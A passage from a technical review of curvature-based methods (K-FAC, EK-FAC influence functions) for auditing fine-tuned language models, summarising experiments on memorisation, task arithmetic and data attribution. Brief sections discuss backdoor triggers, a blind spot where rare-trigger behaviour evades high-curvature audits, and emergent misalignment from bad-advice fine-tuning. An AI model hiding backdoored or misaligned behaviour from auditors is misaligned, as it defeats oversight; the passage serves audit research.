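u_i v_jᵀ is a direction with curvature λ_i μ_j. It is called a rank-one component because it responds to a single pattern in the inputs, v_j, and adds a single pattern to the outputs, u_i. Its curvature is high if v_j is often strong in the activations and u_i has a large effect on the model's predictions. There are as many of these directions as weights.

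In the earlier example, two weights had identical effects and every Fisher entry was 100. The diagonal gave high scores to opposite changes that cancelled out. If the two weights belong to the same row and their inputs are always equal, K-FAC gives one direction that moves them together, with curvature 200, and one that moves them apart, with curvature 0. It correctly gives the opposite changes a total score of 0 nats and raising both weights by 0.1 a score of 2 nats.

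Rotating a layer's inputs and outputs changes its diagonal scores but not its K-FAC scores, because the eigenvectors of A and G rotate with the weights.

K-FAC's directions and the curvatures along them are still approximate. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that, because of the independence assumption, the products λ_i μ_j only approximate the true curvatures. EK-FAC, the variant that researchers use to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, re-estimates the curvature along each direction but keeps the same directions. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that, among networks trained on images of digits, these directions matched the true eigenvectors less well in deeper networks, an error that EK-FAC cannot correct.

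K-FAC directions can still be accurate enough to be useful. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. They then trained it on pictures of clothing, changing its weights only in directions where the loss on digits was nearly flat. Directions from K-FAC preserved the classifier's skill at digits nearly as well as those from the Gauss–Newton matrix, a curvature matrix that equals the Fisher matrix for models of this kind.

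### Removing the flat directions from a language model

K-FAC directions can separate some of a language model's abilities. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model used to recite training text word for word. They studied OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public, and did not compare it to a fine-tuned version.

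They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and computed A and G for the matrices in its feed-forward layers. The derivatives came from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so G estimates the true Fisher. At the input to layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23 per cent more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the steepest tenth 26 per cent more strongly.

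The next step was to remove the flat directions. Merullo and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as a sum of its components,

W = Σ_ij C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, with C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j,

and sorted the components by λ_i μ_j. They kept the steepest ones until these accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

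To measure recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The unedited model did so for 99.9 per cent of the passages and the edited model for 3.4 per cent. On famous historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the edit, the rate fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
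|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic was quite specific. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its score on computer science questions barely changed. Among facts, the edit mostly preserved accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the rarest relations, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78 per cent.

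Scores for single weights could not have shown this pattern, because each removed component is spread over an entire matrix. But the flat directions are not specific to memorised text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its arithmetic, or that precise calculation may need directions that little other text uses. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

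### Why memorised text looks flat on average

Earlier studies measured curvature one example at a time and found that the loss is sharply curved around memorised examples. This seems to contradict these results because K-FAC averages curvature over many texts.

Suppose that reciting a passage depends on a direction with curvature 100 on that passage and 0 on every other text, while a direction that helps with grammar has curvature 1 on every text. If the reference inputs are 1 million texts and include the passage once, the average curvatures are 0.0001 and 1. The first direction has 100 times the curvature of the second on the passage, but only 1/10,000 of it on average. Other memorised passages depend on other directions, so their curvature doesn't add up along any one direction, as it does when many texts share a direction.

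K-FAC can exaggerate the difference because it averages the input pattern and the output derivative separately over a million texts, then multiplies the averages. If both appear only with that passage, K-FAC gives the first direction a curvature of 10⁻¹⁰, while the true average is 10⁻⁴.

A behaviour that fine-tuning tied to a rare trigger phrase would also show low curvature on general text, for the same reasons, so an auditor who examined only the highest-curvature directions would miss it.

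### How much does the curvature add?

Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit that needs neither texts nor gradients. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into rank-one components, ordered by how strongly they amplify their inputs, and removes the weakest. A third method, BalancedSubnet, uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to remove. The table compares the three methods. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

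| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

SVD did about as well as K-FAC. On the 500 training passages in the test, 3.4 and 3.0 per cent are 17 and 15 passages, a difference small enough to be chance, as is the gap on the 512 quotations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curvature, because SVD worked best on layer 21 alone and the two methods therefore edited different layers. Still, much of the benefit may have come from removing rank-one components of almost any sensible kind. A control that removed random components would help to settle this.

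Other results favour K-FAC. The OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights still reproduced 27.7 per cent of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6 per cent after the SVD edit. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier on data in which a tenth of the images had random labels. Both edits reduced the share of these labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. K-FAC also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent, while SVD raised it only to 67.8 per cent.

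The differences between arithmetic, facts and reasoning are the most interesting result for locating behaviours, but the benchmark comparison leaves out SVD, so it can't show whether the pattern depends on curvature. It does include BalancedSubnet, which kept far more of the model's arithmetic than K-FAC did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 67.5 per cent, the BalancedSubnet version 61.0 and the K-FAC version 44.7. So it is possible to suppress recitation of particular passages without losing as much arithmetic, even though both depend on flat directions.

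The K-FAC edit also needed some labelled examples. Computing the directions takes no labels, but Merullo and colleagues chose the layers by trying many combinations and measuring how much memorised text each one suppressed. An auditor who doesn't know what behaviour to look for couldn't choose layers this way.

### Reading a fine-tuning change in K-FAC directions

To apply K-FAC to a fine-tuned model, an auditor would decompose the weight change ΔW instead of W. Each direction then has a coefficient

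c_ij = u_iᵀΔWv_j,

and the predicted shift in outputs from that matrix is

½ Σ_ij λ_i μ_j c_ij².

Each term is a Fisher change score for a direction. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to limit the side effects of training. Using the separate terms to locate a behaviour in an ordinary fine-tuned model would extend the published experiments.

For example, suppose that G has eigenvalues 4 and 0.1 and A has eigenvalues 25 and 1, which gives four directions:

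| Direction | Curvature λμ | Coefficient c | Score ½λμc² |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 4 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.050 |

The flattest direction has the highest score, 57 per cent of the 0.0875-nat total, because the matrix moved so far along it. Merullo and colleagues' edit ranks directions by curvature alone, so it would remove this one first.

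An auditor could then add the highest-scoring components, c_ij u_i v_jᵀ, to the base model and, as a control, separately add the same number of random directions with coefficients of the same total size. The largest singular components of ΔW would be another useful comparison, since SVD did so well on memorised text. If these reproduce the behaviour as well as the highest-scoring components do, the curvature has added little.

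A direction is easier to interpret than a single weight because the auditor can search for the texts that most strongly activate v_j, which may suggest when the change takes effect. But the auditor may have to examine many directions. Although a LoRA change of rank 16 is a sum of 16 rank-one matrices, these rarely line up with the K-FAC directions, so the change can be spread over millions of them.

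### New behaviour in flat directions

Developers can teach a model a great deal without moving it far in steep directions. Ikram and colleagues computed K-FAC on Wikipedia text for five matrices of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained the model on 3,000 factual edits while removing the steep directions from each gradient. The share of edited questions that the model answered as intended rose from 2.1 to 80.5 per cent, while its score on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, stayed at 69.5 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrices reached 46.8 per cent on the edits and lowered the model's GSM8K score from 73.5 to 50.0.

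Xiao and colleagues point out that Adam rescales the gradients after this step, which can move the weights back into steep directions. Their method restricts the weight change itself. With it, Gemma-3-1B went from solving no GSM8K problems to solving 36.9 per cent, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Its average score on three tests of general knowledge fell from 24.2 to 22.9 per cent, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 18.1 per cent.

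A K-FAC score computed on general text can therefore be low for a change that matters a lot on other prompts.

The order of the directions does contain information about side effects. Xiao and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights to unlearn facts about invented authors, using either flat directions or the same number of random or steep ones. Training in flat directions removed more of the unwanted facts than training in the others, and it preserved the model's other knowledge. With random or steep directions, the model lost some of its general ability at the highest learning rate.

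The size of the scores was much less reliable. In the same model, a LoRA version of the method shifted the outputs on texts about the other authors by 0.013 to 0.074 nats, depending on the settings. The K-FAC formula predicted shifts of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 9 × 10⁻⁸ nats, roughly a million to 25 million times too small. Predicted and measured shifts did rise and fall together when only the learning rate or only the number of excluded steep directions changed.

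A scaling error, such as averaging gradients before squaring them, could explain part of the gap, but the gap varied about 30-fold between settings. The test was also unusually hard, because choosing directions with low estimated curvature favours those whose curvature K-FAC underestimates, and higher-order effects can dominate when the quadratic term is small. The formula might do better on ordinary fine-tuning, but an auditor would still need to compare the total with the measured KL divergence before interpreting any score in nats.

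### Confining a change to its own task

TaLoS trained insensitive weights so that a developer could add together the changes from several tasks without interference. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, use K-FAC for the same purpose. While training on one task, they add a penalty of the form

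β Σ_l τ_lᵀ(B_l ⊗ A_l)τ_l,

where τ_l is the weight change in layer l and β sets the strength of the penalty. A_l is the activation matrix and B_l the gradient matrix, both computed on the other tasks. The penalty resembles the EWC penalty with interactions included, except that it estimates the squared change in the network's output vector instead of the KL divergence. Developers can share A_l and B_l without sharing the data behind them.

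The method works best with a linearised network, in which a first-order approximation around the base weights replaces the original model. In such a network, the change in the output is exactly proportional to the weight change, so the only errors in the penalty come from K-FAC. Porrello and colleagues trained the image classifier CLIP ViT-B/32 on eight tasks and added the eight weight changes together:

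| Penalty during training | Average accuracy on the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Diagonal curvature | 80.1% |
| K-FAC | 85.8% |

The last two rows give direct evidence that interactions within a matrix matter, since including them gained another 5.7 points over the diagonal. K-FAC also did slightly better than a method that reached 85.0 per cent using the other tasks' data directly.

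Subtracting a task's weight change from the base model also removed that ability more completely with the penalty than without it. Accuracy on the target task fell to 3.4 per cent with the penalty and 9.3 per cent without it, while accuracy on a control task was 62.4 and 60.5 per cent respectively.

The choice of reference images mattered fairly little. Porrello and colleagues got 84.7 per cent when they used matrices computed once on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for all eight tasks. The K-FAC penalty helped less with language. On six tasks with the language model T5-base, it raised average accuracy from 76.9 to 78.7 per cent, while the method with access to the other tasks' data reached 81.3.

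Porrello and colleagues also measured what they call task localisation. For an input x and a weight change τ, they computed

‖J(x)τ‖²,

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. This estimates how much the change affects the output for that input. With the K-FAC penalty, the values were close to zero for images from other tasks and clearly higher for images from the task's own training data. Without it, the two groups overlapped much more. The separation also appeared in networks that were not linearised, where TaLoS produced a weaker version of it.

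This measure shows which images a change affects, but not which layer or direction is responsible. Its values on other tasks are low partly because the penalty trains the network to keep them low. An auditor could adapt the measure by including only one matrix's part of τ at a time. To first order, the resulting output changes add up to the effect of the whole change, so they would show how much each matrix contributes on a given prompt. Porrello and colleagues report only the effect of the whole change.

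## Can influence functions link a changed behaviour to weights?

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and it now relies on the same curvature matrices as the methods above. It ranks training examples, not weights. But the calculation also predicts a change in every weight, so it may seem to offer a way to link a behaviour to particular weights.

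### From a training example to a behaviour

Suppose that training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss J over N examples. Adding a little extra emphasis ε to one example, z, moves the minimum to a point where

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at θ* gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, where H holds the second derivatives of J. The loss on z is minus its log-probability. If g is the gradient of that log-probability, then

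dθ/dε = H⁻¹g.

This vector is the predicted change in every weight per unit of extra emphasis. Let q be the gradient of b, the measure of behaviour used earlier for signed scores. The influence of z on b is then

qᵀH⁻¹g.

Leaving z out of the training data corresponds to ε = −1/N. If an example has an influence of 500 in a set of 5,000, leaving it out should lower b by about 0.1.

An influence function divides by curvature because it predicts how far an example would move the weights. This makes flat directions count for more, since the weights can move further along them before the loss on other examples rises enough to stop the movement. A Fisher change score multiplies by curvature instead, because it measures the effect of a movement that has already happened.

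The formula has the same form as the sum of the signed scores, but replaces the actual Δθ with the change that one example would cause. The base model's weights don't appear in it, so the result doesn't depend on what the model was like before fine-tuning. It therefore attributes the behaviour to training examples and can't by itself attribute the change to weights.

### Damping and EK-FAC

Neural networks have many directions with zero or even negative curvature, where the inverse of H either doesn't exist or makes no sense. Researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for a language model's usual loss, and add a small constant λ to every eigenvalue:

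influence ≈ qᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g.

Adding λ to each curvature is called damping. With λ = 0.01, the formula multiplies the gradient's component along a direction with curvature 0.0001 by 99 instead of 10,000, while a direction with curvature 100 is almost unaffected. If λ is much larger than all the curvatures, the formula reduces to approximately the dot product qᵀg divided by λ, and the curvature has almost no effect.

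EK-FAC makes the inverse practical to compute by treating each weight matrix separately. It expresses many sampled gradients in the directions that K-FAC provides, then averages their squared entries to get a curvature for each direction. To apply the inverse to a new gradient, it rotates the gradient into these directions, divides each entry by its curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back, so it never has to invert a large matrix.

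The stored quantities still take a lot of memory. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated about 70 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. Computing gradients for the training documents took even more work. Scoring all the pretraining data for one question would have required about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents. A fine-tuning set may have only a few thousand examples, which makes the calculation far more practical in an audit.

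### Splitting the influence by layer

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so the influence is a sum with one term per layer:

influence ≈ Σ_l q_lᵀ(F_l + λI)⁻¹g_l.

Here q_l, F_l and g_l are the parts of q, F and g that belong to layer l. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which brought EK-FAC influence functions to large language models, split its scores this way.

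A model with two layers, each with one weight, illustrates the split. Let b be the log-probability of a medical answer without a warning. The gradient of b is 2 in layer 1 and 1 in layer 2, and the curvature plus damping is 4 in layer 1 and 0.5 in layer 2. Fine-tuning has brought the model to a minimum of its loss on three examples, X, Y and Z.

| Example | Gradient, layer 1 | Gradient, layer 2 | Influence through layer 1 | Influence through layer 2 | Total |
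|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Y | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Z | −3 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For X, the product of the two gradients is 2 in both layers. Layer 2 contributes eight times as much influence only because it is eight times flatter. Y's influence is split differently between the layers, with opposite signs. The split therefore depends on both the behaviour and the training example.

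At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so their influences do too, in every layer. Adding up the influences therefore can't show how far fine-tuning moved the behaviour or which layer moved it.

Suppose fine-tuning changed the weight in layer 1 by 0.3 and the weight in layer 2 by 0.05. The signed scores are 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, so layer 1 accounts for most of the change in behaviour, but X, the example that most favours the behaviour, acts mainly through layer 2. Both results can hold because the signed scores describe the change that fine-tuning made, while the influence describes what a little more of X would do now.

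In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that attention matrices in a small transformer held 25 per cent of the analysed weights but contributed 14.5 per cent of the influence, about half as much per weight as the feed-forward matrices. The researchers take this as support for the view that feed-forward layers store most factual associations. The support is weak because these shares of influence measure how the layers would respond to more training, and a layer can respond strongly without storing the fact in question.

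A split also can't include weights that the calculation left out. Ruis and colleagues analysed only feed-forward layers, and Bao and colleagues left out layer normalisation. Both analyses would therefore miss a skill carried by layer-normalisation weights, as happens in the RoBERTa regions that He and colleagues identified.

### What influence functions approximate

The obvious test of an influence function is to remove an example, train again and see what changes. The estimates match well in simple models such as logistic regression but often poorly in neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

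- **Starting point.** Retraining usually starts from random weights, while the formula describes a small move from the trained ones. A network has many good solutions, and a new run may reach a different one.
- **Damping.** Adding λ has the same effect as penalising movement away from the trained weights, which retraining doesn't do.
- **Unfinished training.** Developers usually stop before the loss reaches a minimum. Some of the change after retraining then comes from training for longer, not from removing the example.
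- **Linearisation.** The formula assumes that the weights respond in proportion to ε.
- **Numerical error.** The inverse is only approximate.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every task Bae and colleagues studied. The other two were at least ten times smaller in most networks. They conclude that influence functions approximate a different quantity fairly accurately, which they call the proximal Bregman response function.

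For a language model, that question is easy to write down using KL divergence. Start from the trained model and look for the weight change Δ that maximises

ε log p(z) − KL(current outputs ‖ new outputs) − (λ/2)‖Δ‖²,

where the KL divergence is averaged over the training inputs. For a small Δ, and leaving out a constant, this is approximately

ε gᵀΔ − ½ΔᵀFΔ − (λ/2)‖Δ‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = ε(F + λI)⁻¹g, which is the damped influence formula. So the formula describes how best to make one example more likely while changing the model's other outputs and its weights as little as possible. *Steering by Influence* notes that the formula gives the exact derivative for this problem even when the model hasn't reached a minimum of its training loss.

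Retraining is a demanding standard partly because one example among thousands usually has a small effect, while a new random seed can have a large one. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated a retraining test on image classifiers with five seeds. The main methods agreed with one another within each seed, but their accuracy varied substantially between seeds. They suggest that either the test is unreliable or influence functions don't capture the real effect of removing an example. Still, an auditor who asks whether a model would have behaved differently without certain data is asking about retraining, so a good answer to Bae and colleagues' question may not be enough.

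### Do the rankings predict retraining?

Removing many examples at once gives a larger effect to measure. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a model, used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 50 validation examples, removed the top ones and fine-tuned again with five seeds. They compared this with removing random examples and with ranking by the gradient dot product, which ignores curvature.

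| Test | Examples removed | Random | Dot product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, perplexity on Wikipedia text | 50 | 22.09 | 22.16 | 22.49 |
| GPT-2, perplexity on Wikipedia text | 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| 7B model, accuracy on DROP | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 7B model, accuracy on RACE | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Higher perplexity and lower accuracy mean the removed examples mattered more. In GPT-2, removing 50 examples chosen with EK-FAC did slightly more damage than removing 300 chosen with the dot product. EK-FAC's advantage was less consistent on the reading tests, DROP and RACE. When Ruis and colleagues removed 1,000 examples from DROP, for instance, the dot product did just as well. They measured the damage on the same 50 examples they had used to compute the influence, so the results don't show how well the rankings apply to new questions.

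Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral chat models with 7 billion weights, using LoRA, and checked whether influence functions could find training examples of the expected kind. One test mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones. They then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and checked how often the top-ranked training example was also harmful. These are the results for Llama 2:

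| Harmful share of the data | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Similar activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

LiSSA and DataInf are two ways of approximating the inverse. The method in the last column uses no gradients and instead finds training examples that produce similar internal activations. In the bottom row, all three gradient methods did worse than choosing an example at random, which would have been right 8 per cent of the time. Perhaps a few harmless examples with very large gradients came first in almost every ranking.

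Influence functions also performed poorly on backdoors, which are trigger phrases that switch on a hidden behaviour. For Llama 2, they identified an example with the right trigger in 72 to 73 per cent of cases when the data contained one trigger, but only 26 to 43 per cent when it contained five. The activation method scored 100 per cent in both settings. Influence functions did well on arithmetic problems, where 98 to 99 per cent of the top-ranked examples were of the right type.

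Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. The first is that the curvature matrix is close to zero in most directions, so applying its damped inverse is almost the same as dividing by λ. This is less convincing than it sounds because the gradients of training examples lie in the few directions that do have curvature, so the effect of damping depends on how large λ is compared with the curvature there. The second reason is that it is uncertain how far the model has converged during fine-tuning, and the rankings were unstable from one checkpoint to another.

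The third reason is that a change in weights may not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data and on harmless data moved its weights equally far, by 0.13, but the success rate of harmful requests rose by 90.7 percentage points with the harmful data and 0.2 with the harmless data. This is good evidence against using the size of Δθ to measure a change in behaviour, but weaker evidence against influence functions, because they multiply the predicted weight change by the gradient of a particular behaviour.

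Unlike Ruis and colleagues, Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC, and they mostly measured whether a method found the examples that a person would expect to matter, which may not be the examples whose removal changes the model. However, they also trained models on the examples that each method selected. On two of the three datasets, the examples selected by influence functions gave worse results than those selected by the activation method, so unsuitable tests can't explain all the failures.

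### How accurate is EK-FAC itself?

Bao and colleagues measured how closely methods that need less compute reproduce the influence formula. They trained a transformer with about 1.6 million analysed weights, chose ten test passages and ranked 500 training passages by their influence on each. As the reference, they used conjugate gradient, a slow method that solves for H⁻¹g step by step.

| Method | Rank correlation with the reference | Preparation | Time to score 500 passages |
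|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | reference | none | 914 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, feed-forward layers only | 0.523 | 1.1 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |

EK-FAC matched the reference ranking most closely of the methods tested, and once prepared it was about 250 times faster than the reference. But the correlation was 0.612, so the two rankings order many passages differently. The experiment did not retrain the model, so it can't show whether the reference ranking was right.

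The results of a second experiment depended heavily on damping. Bao and colleagues traced a fine-tuned model's factual answers to pretraining data, using a formula that includes the curvature of both the base and the fine-tuned model. The formula beat the alternatives when the damping λ was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, but even the best results were far from perfect. At 10⁻⁴, its lead over the dot product was small.

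Kreer and colleagues compared EK-FAC with retraining in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They fine-tuned the model on each of 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages, then correlated predicted losses with measured ones. EK-FAC scored 0.221 and the gradient-similarity method 0.198, with standard deviations above 0.1. Their own method scored 0.110. It adds random noise to the trained weights and checks which examples' losses rise and fall together, so it needs no matrix inverse. At this size, using curvature barely improved the predictions, and none of the methods predicted retraining well.

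They also tried a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, asking which of 400 training passages influenced an answer about an assistant's objectives. A person could not readily connect the top-ranked passages to the answer, whether the ranking came from EK-FAC or their own method. With only 400 passages, there may have been no good match. More worryingly, repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. They think this is probably because EK-FAC estimates the Fisher matrix from randomly sampled answers. Averaging over more samples should reduce the variation, and an auditor can measure it by running the calculation twice.

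### Tests on emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This resembles the situation an auditor would face, because the behaviour looks quite different from the training data.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Another language model then judged its answers to 44 other questions and classed about 45 per cent as misaligned. To get a gradient for the behaviour, they sampled ten answers to each question and weighted each answer's gradient by how its alignment score compared with the average for that question. This removes features that all the answers share, such as being in English. They then ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them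 and fine-tuned again, with 12 runs for each choice:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Every training example was bad advice, so EK-FAC did more than separate good examples from bad ones. A classifier trained to recognise harmful text was less useful, since removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. The EK-FAC results also held when the researchers computed influence from only half the questions and then tested on all of them, which addresses a weakness in the experiments of Ruis and colleagues.

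But the effect was modest. Without the most influential fifth of the data, the model still gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, and a random 5 per cent of the examples produced roughly as much misalignment as the full dataset. No small group of examples was responsible, just as no single set of weights was necessary in the random-mask experiments. Cosine similarity between gradients worked almost as well as EK-FAC, so most of the useful information again came from the gradients.

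The rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between different seeds of the same model, but the correlation was much lower and sometimes negative between different models. An auditor without the model's weights therefore can't rely on a substitute model.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the gradient of an answer with the gradient of an internal "evil" direction, found by comparing activations. On four datasets that mixed good and bad examples, removing the examples this method scored highest reduced misalignment more than removing those that ordinary influence functions scored highest. A simpler method that only measured how strongly each example activated the direction was 20 times faster. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when the data consisted of mistakes in school mathematics. Gradients may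 therefore be most useful when the link between the data and the behaviour is least obvious.

In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) measured how much a published LoRA adapter raised the probability of each token in the training answers. They then ran a new fine-tune that left the tokens with the largest increases out of the loss. This reduced emergent misalignment 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while leaving out an equal number of random tokens made no difference. Computing the score requires only the two models and the data, not gradients or curvature, but it covers the whole adapter at once. Switching on the adapter in one layer at a time could connect the tokens to layers, though the layers' separate effects may not add up to the effect of the whole adapter.

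### With and without the fine-tuning data

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can use influence functions to decide which examples to read first and test the ranking by retraining without the highest-ranked examples. The test needs several seeds and a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen examples.

Retraining can also link the influential examples to weights. The auditor can fine-tune the base model twice with the same seed, once with the influential examples and once with random examples in their place, and subtract one set of weights from the other. This measures the weight change instead of predicting it. Adding the difference to the base model one layer at a time would test which layers produce the behaviour. Variation between training runs could still obscure the result, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with other seeds and trust only the layers that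 recur.

Without the fine-tuning data, an auditor has no g to put into the formula. The auditor can compute influence for texts that the developer might have used, but the scores only estimate how the finished model would respond to more training on those texts, so a high score is not evidence that the developer used them. If the base model's pretraining data are public, the method of Bao and colleagues can trace an answer back to them, but this shows what the model learned before fine-tuning. The auditor can still use the two sets of weights to compute Fisher change scores and signed scores and to run grafting tests. These all use the actual Δθ, and the only data they need are prompts that bring out the behaviour.

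## Does the Fisher matrix of the base model predict what fine-tuning will damage?

A developer who fine-tunes a model on mathematics usually wants it to keep refusing dangerous requests. The base model's Fisher matrix, averaged over such requests, shows which directions in weight space the refusals depend on. A weight change that avoids those directions should leave the refusals intact, and the developer could use the matrix to identify a change that doesn't before testing the new model. But the matrix describes the model only before fine-tuning, so the accuracy of this prediction depends on how far training moves the weights and whether the sensitive directions stay the same during training.

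### The natural gradient

In this section, g stands for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights along −g, the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given distance in weight space. The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in the 1990s, lowers the loss fastest for a given shift in the model's outputs. To find it, minimise gᵀΔ, the first-order change in the loss, while holding ½ΔᵀFΔ fixed. With a Lagrange multiplier μ, the condition is

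g + μFΔ = 0, which gives Δ = −F⁻¹g/μ.

The natural gradient is therefore F⁻¹g, the same expression that influence functions use for the effect of one training example.

Suppose that two weights have Fisher information of 100 and 1, and that the loss has a gradient of 1 for each. A gradient descent step that shifts the outputs by 0.01 nats moves both weights by 0.014 and lowers the loss by 0.028. A natural-gradient step with the same shift moves the first weight by only 0.0014 and the second by 0.14, which lowers the loss by 0.142. Ordinary training doesn't scale its steps by Fisher information in this way, so it can shift the outputs more than the task requires. Even the natural gradient wouldn't necessarily protect refusals, because its Fisher matrix is normally computed on the fine-tuning texts and not on dangerous requests.

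F is also a metric that measures the distance between nearby models, and it changes as the weights move. In the tea-and-coffee model, increasing the gap between the logits by 0.1 shifts the outputs by 0.00125 nats when "tea" has a probability of 0.5, but by only 0.00005 nats when "tea" has a probability of 0.99. Fine-tuning moves the weights along a path, and the base model's Fisher matrix gives the metric only at the starting point.

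*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that continued pretraining on new text lowered the Fisher information of weights that had started with high values. The paper treats this as a sign of forgetting, but the drop could have less worrying causes. Fisher information falls when a model becomes more confident, even if its answers stay the same. Weights with the highest values in one noisy estimate will also tend to have lower values in the next.

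### Comparing the formula with the measured shift

The simplest test of the base model's Fisher matrix F is to compare ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the change in weights, with the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models on the same reference inputs. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives this formula with an error that grows with the cube of the length of Δθ, assuming that the Fisher matrix changes smoothly. Doubling a small weight change therefore multiplies the predicted KL divergence by four but can multiply the error by eight.

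When the predicted and measured divergences disagree, the estimate of F or the quadratic formula itself may be wrong. To find out which, an auditor can build a model halfway between the base and fine-tuned models and measure its divergence from the base model too. If the quadratic formula holds, the full change produces four times the divergence of the half change. In the tea-and-coffee model, the ratio is 3.98 when the probability of "tea" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but 2.9 when it rises to 0.99. If the ratio is near 4 but the prediction is wrong, the problem is probably in the estimate of F, which may omit interactions or have the wrong scale. If the ratio is far from 4, the formula would give the wrong answer even with a perfect Fisher matrix.

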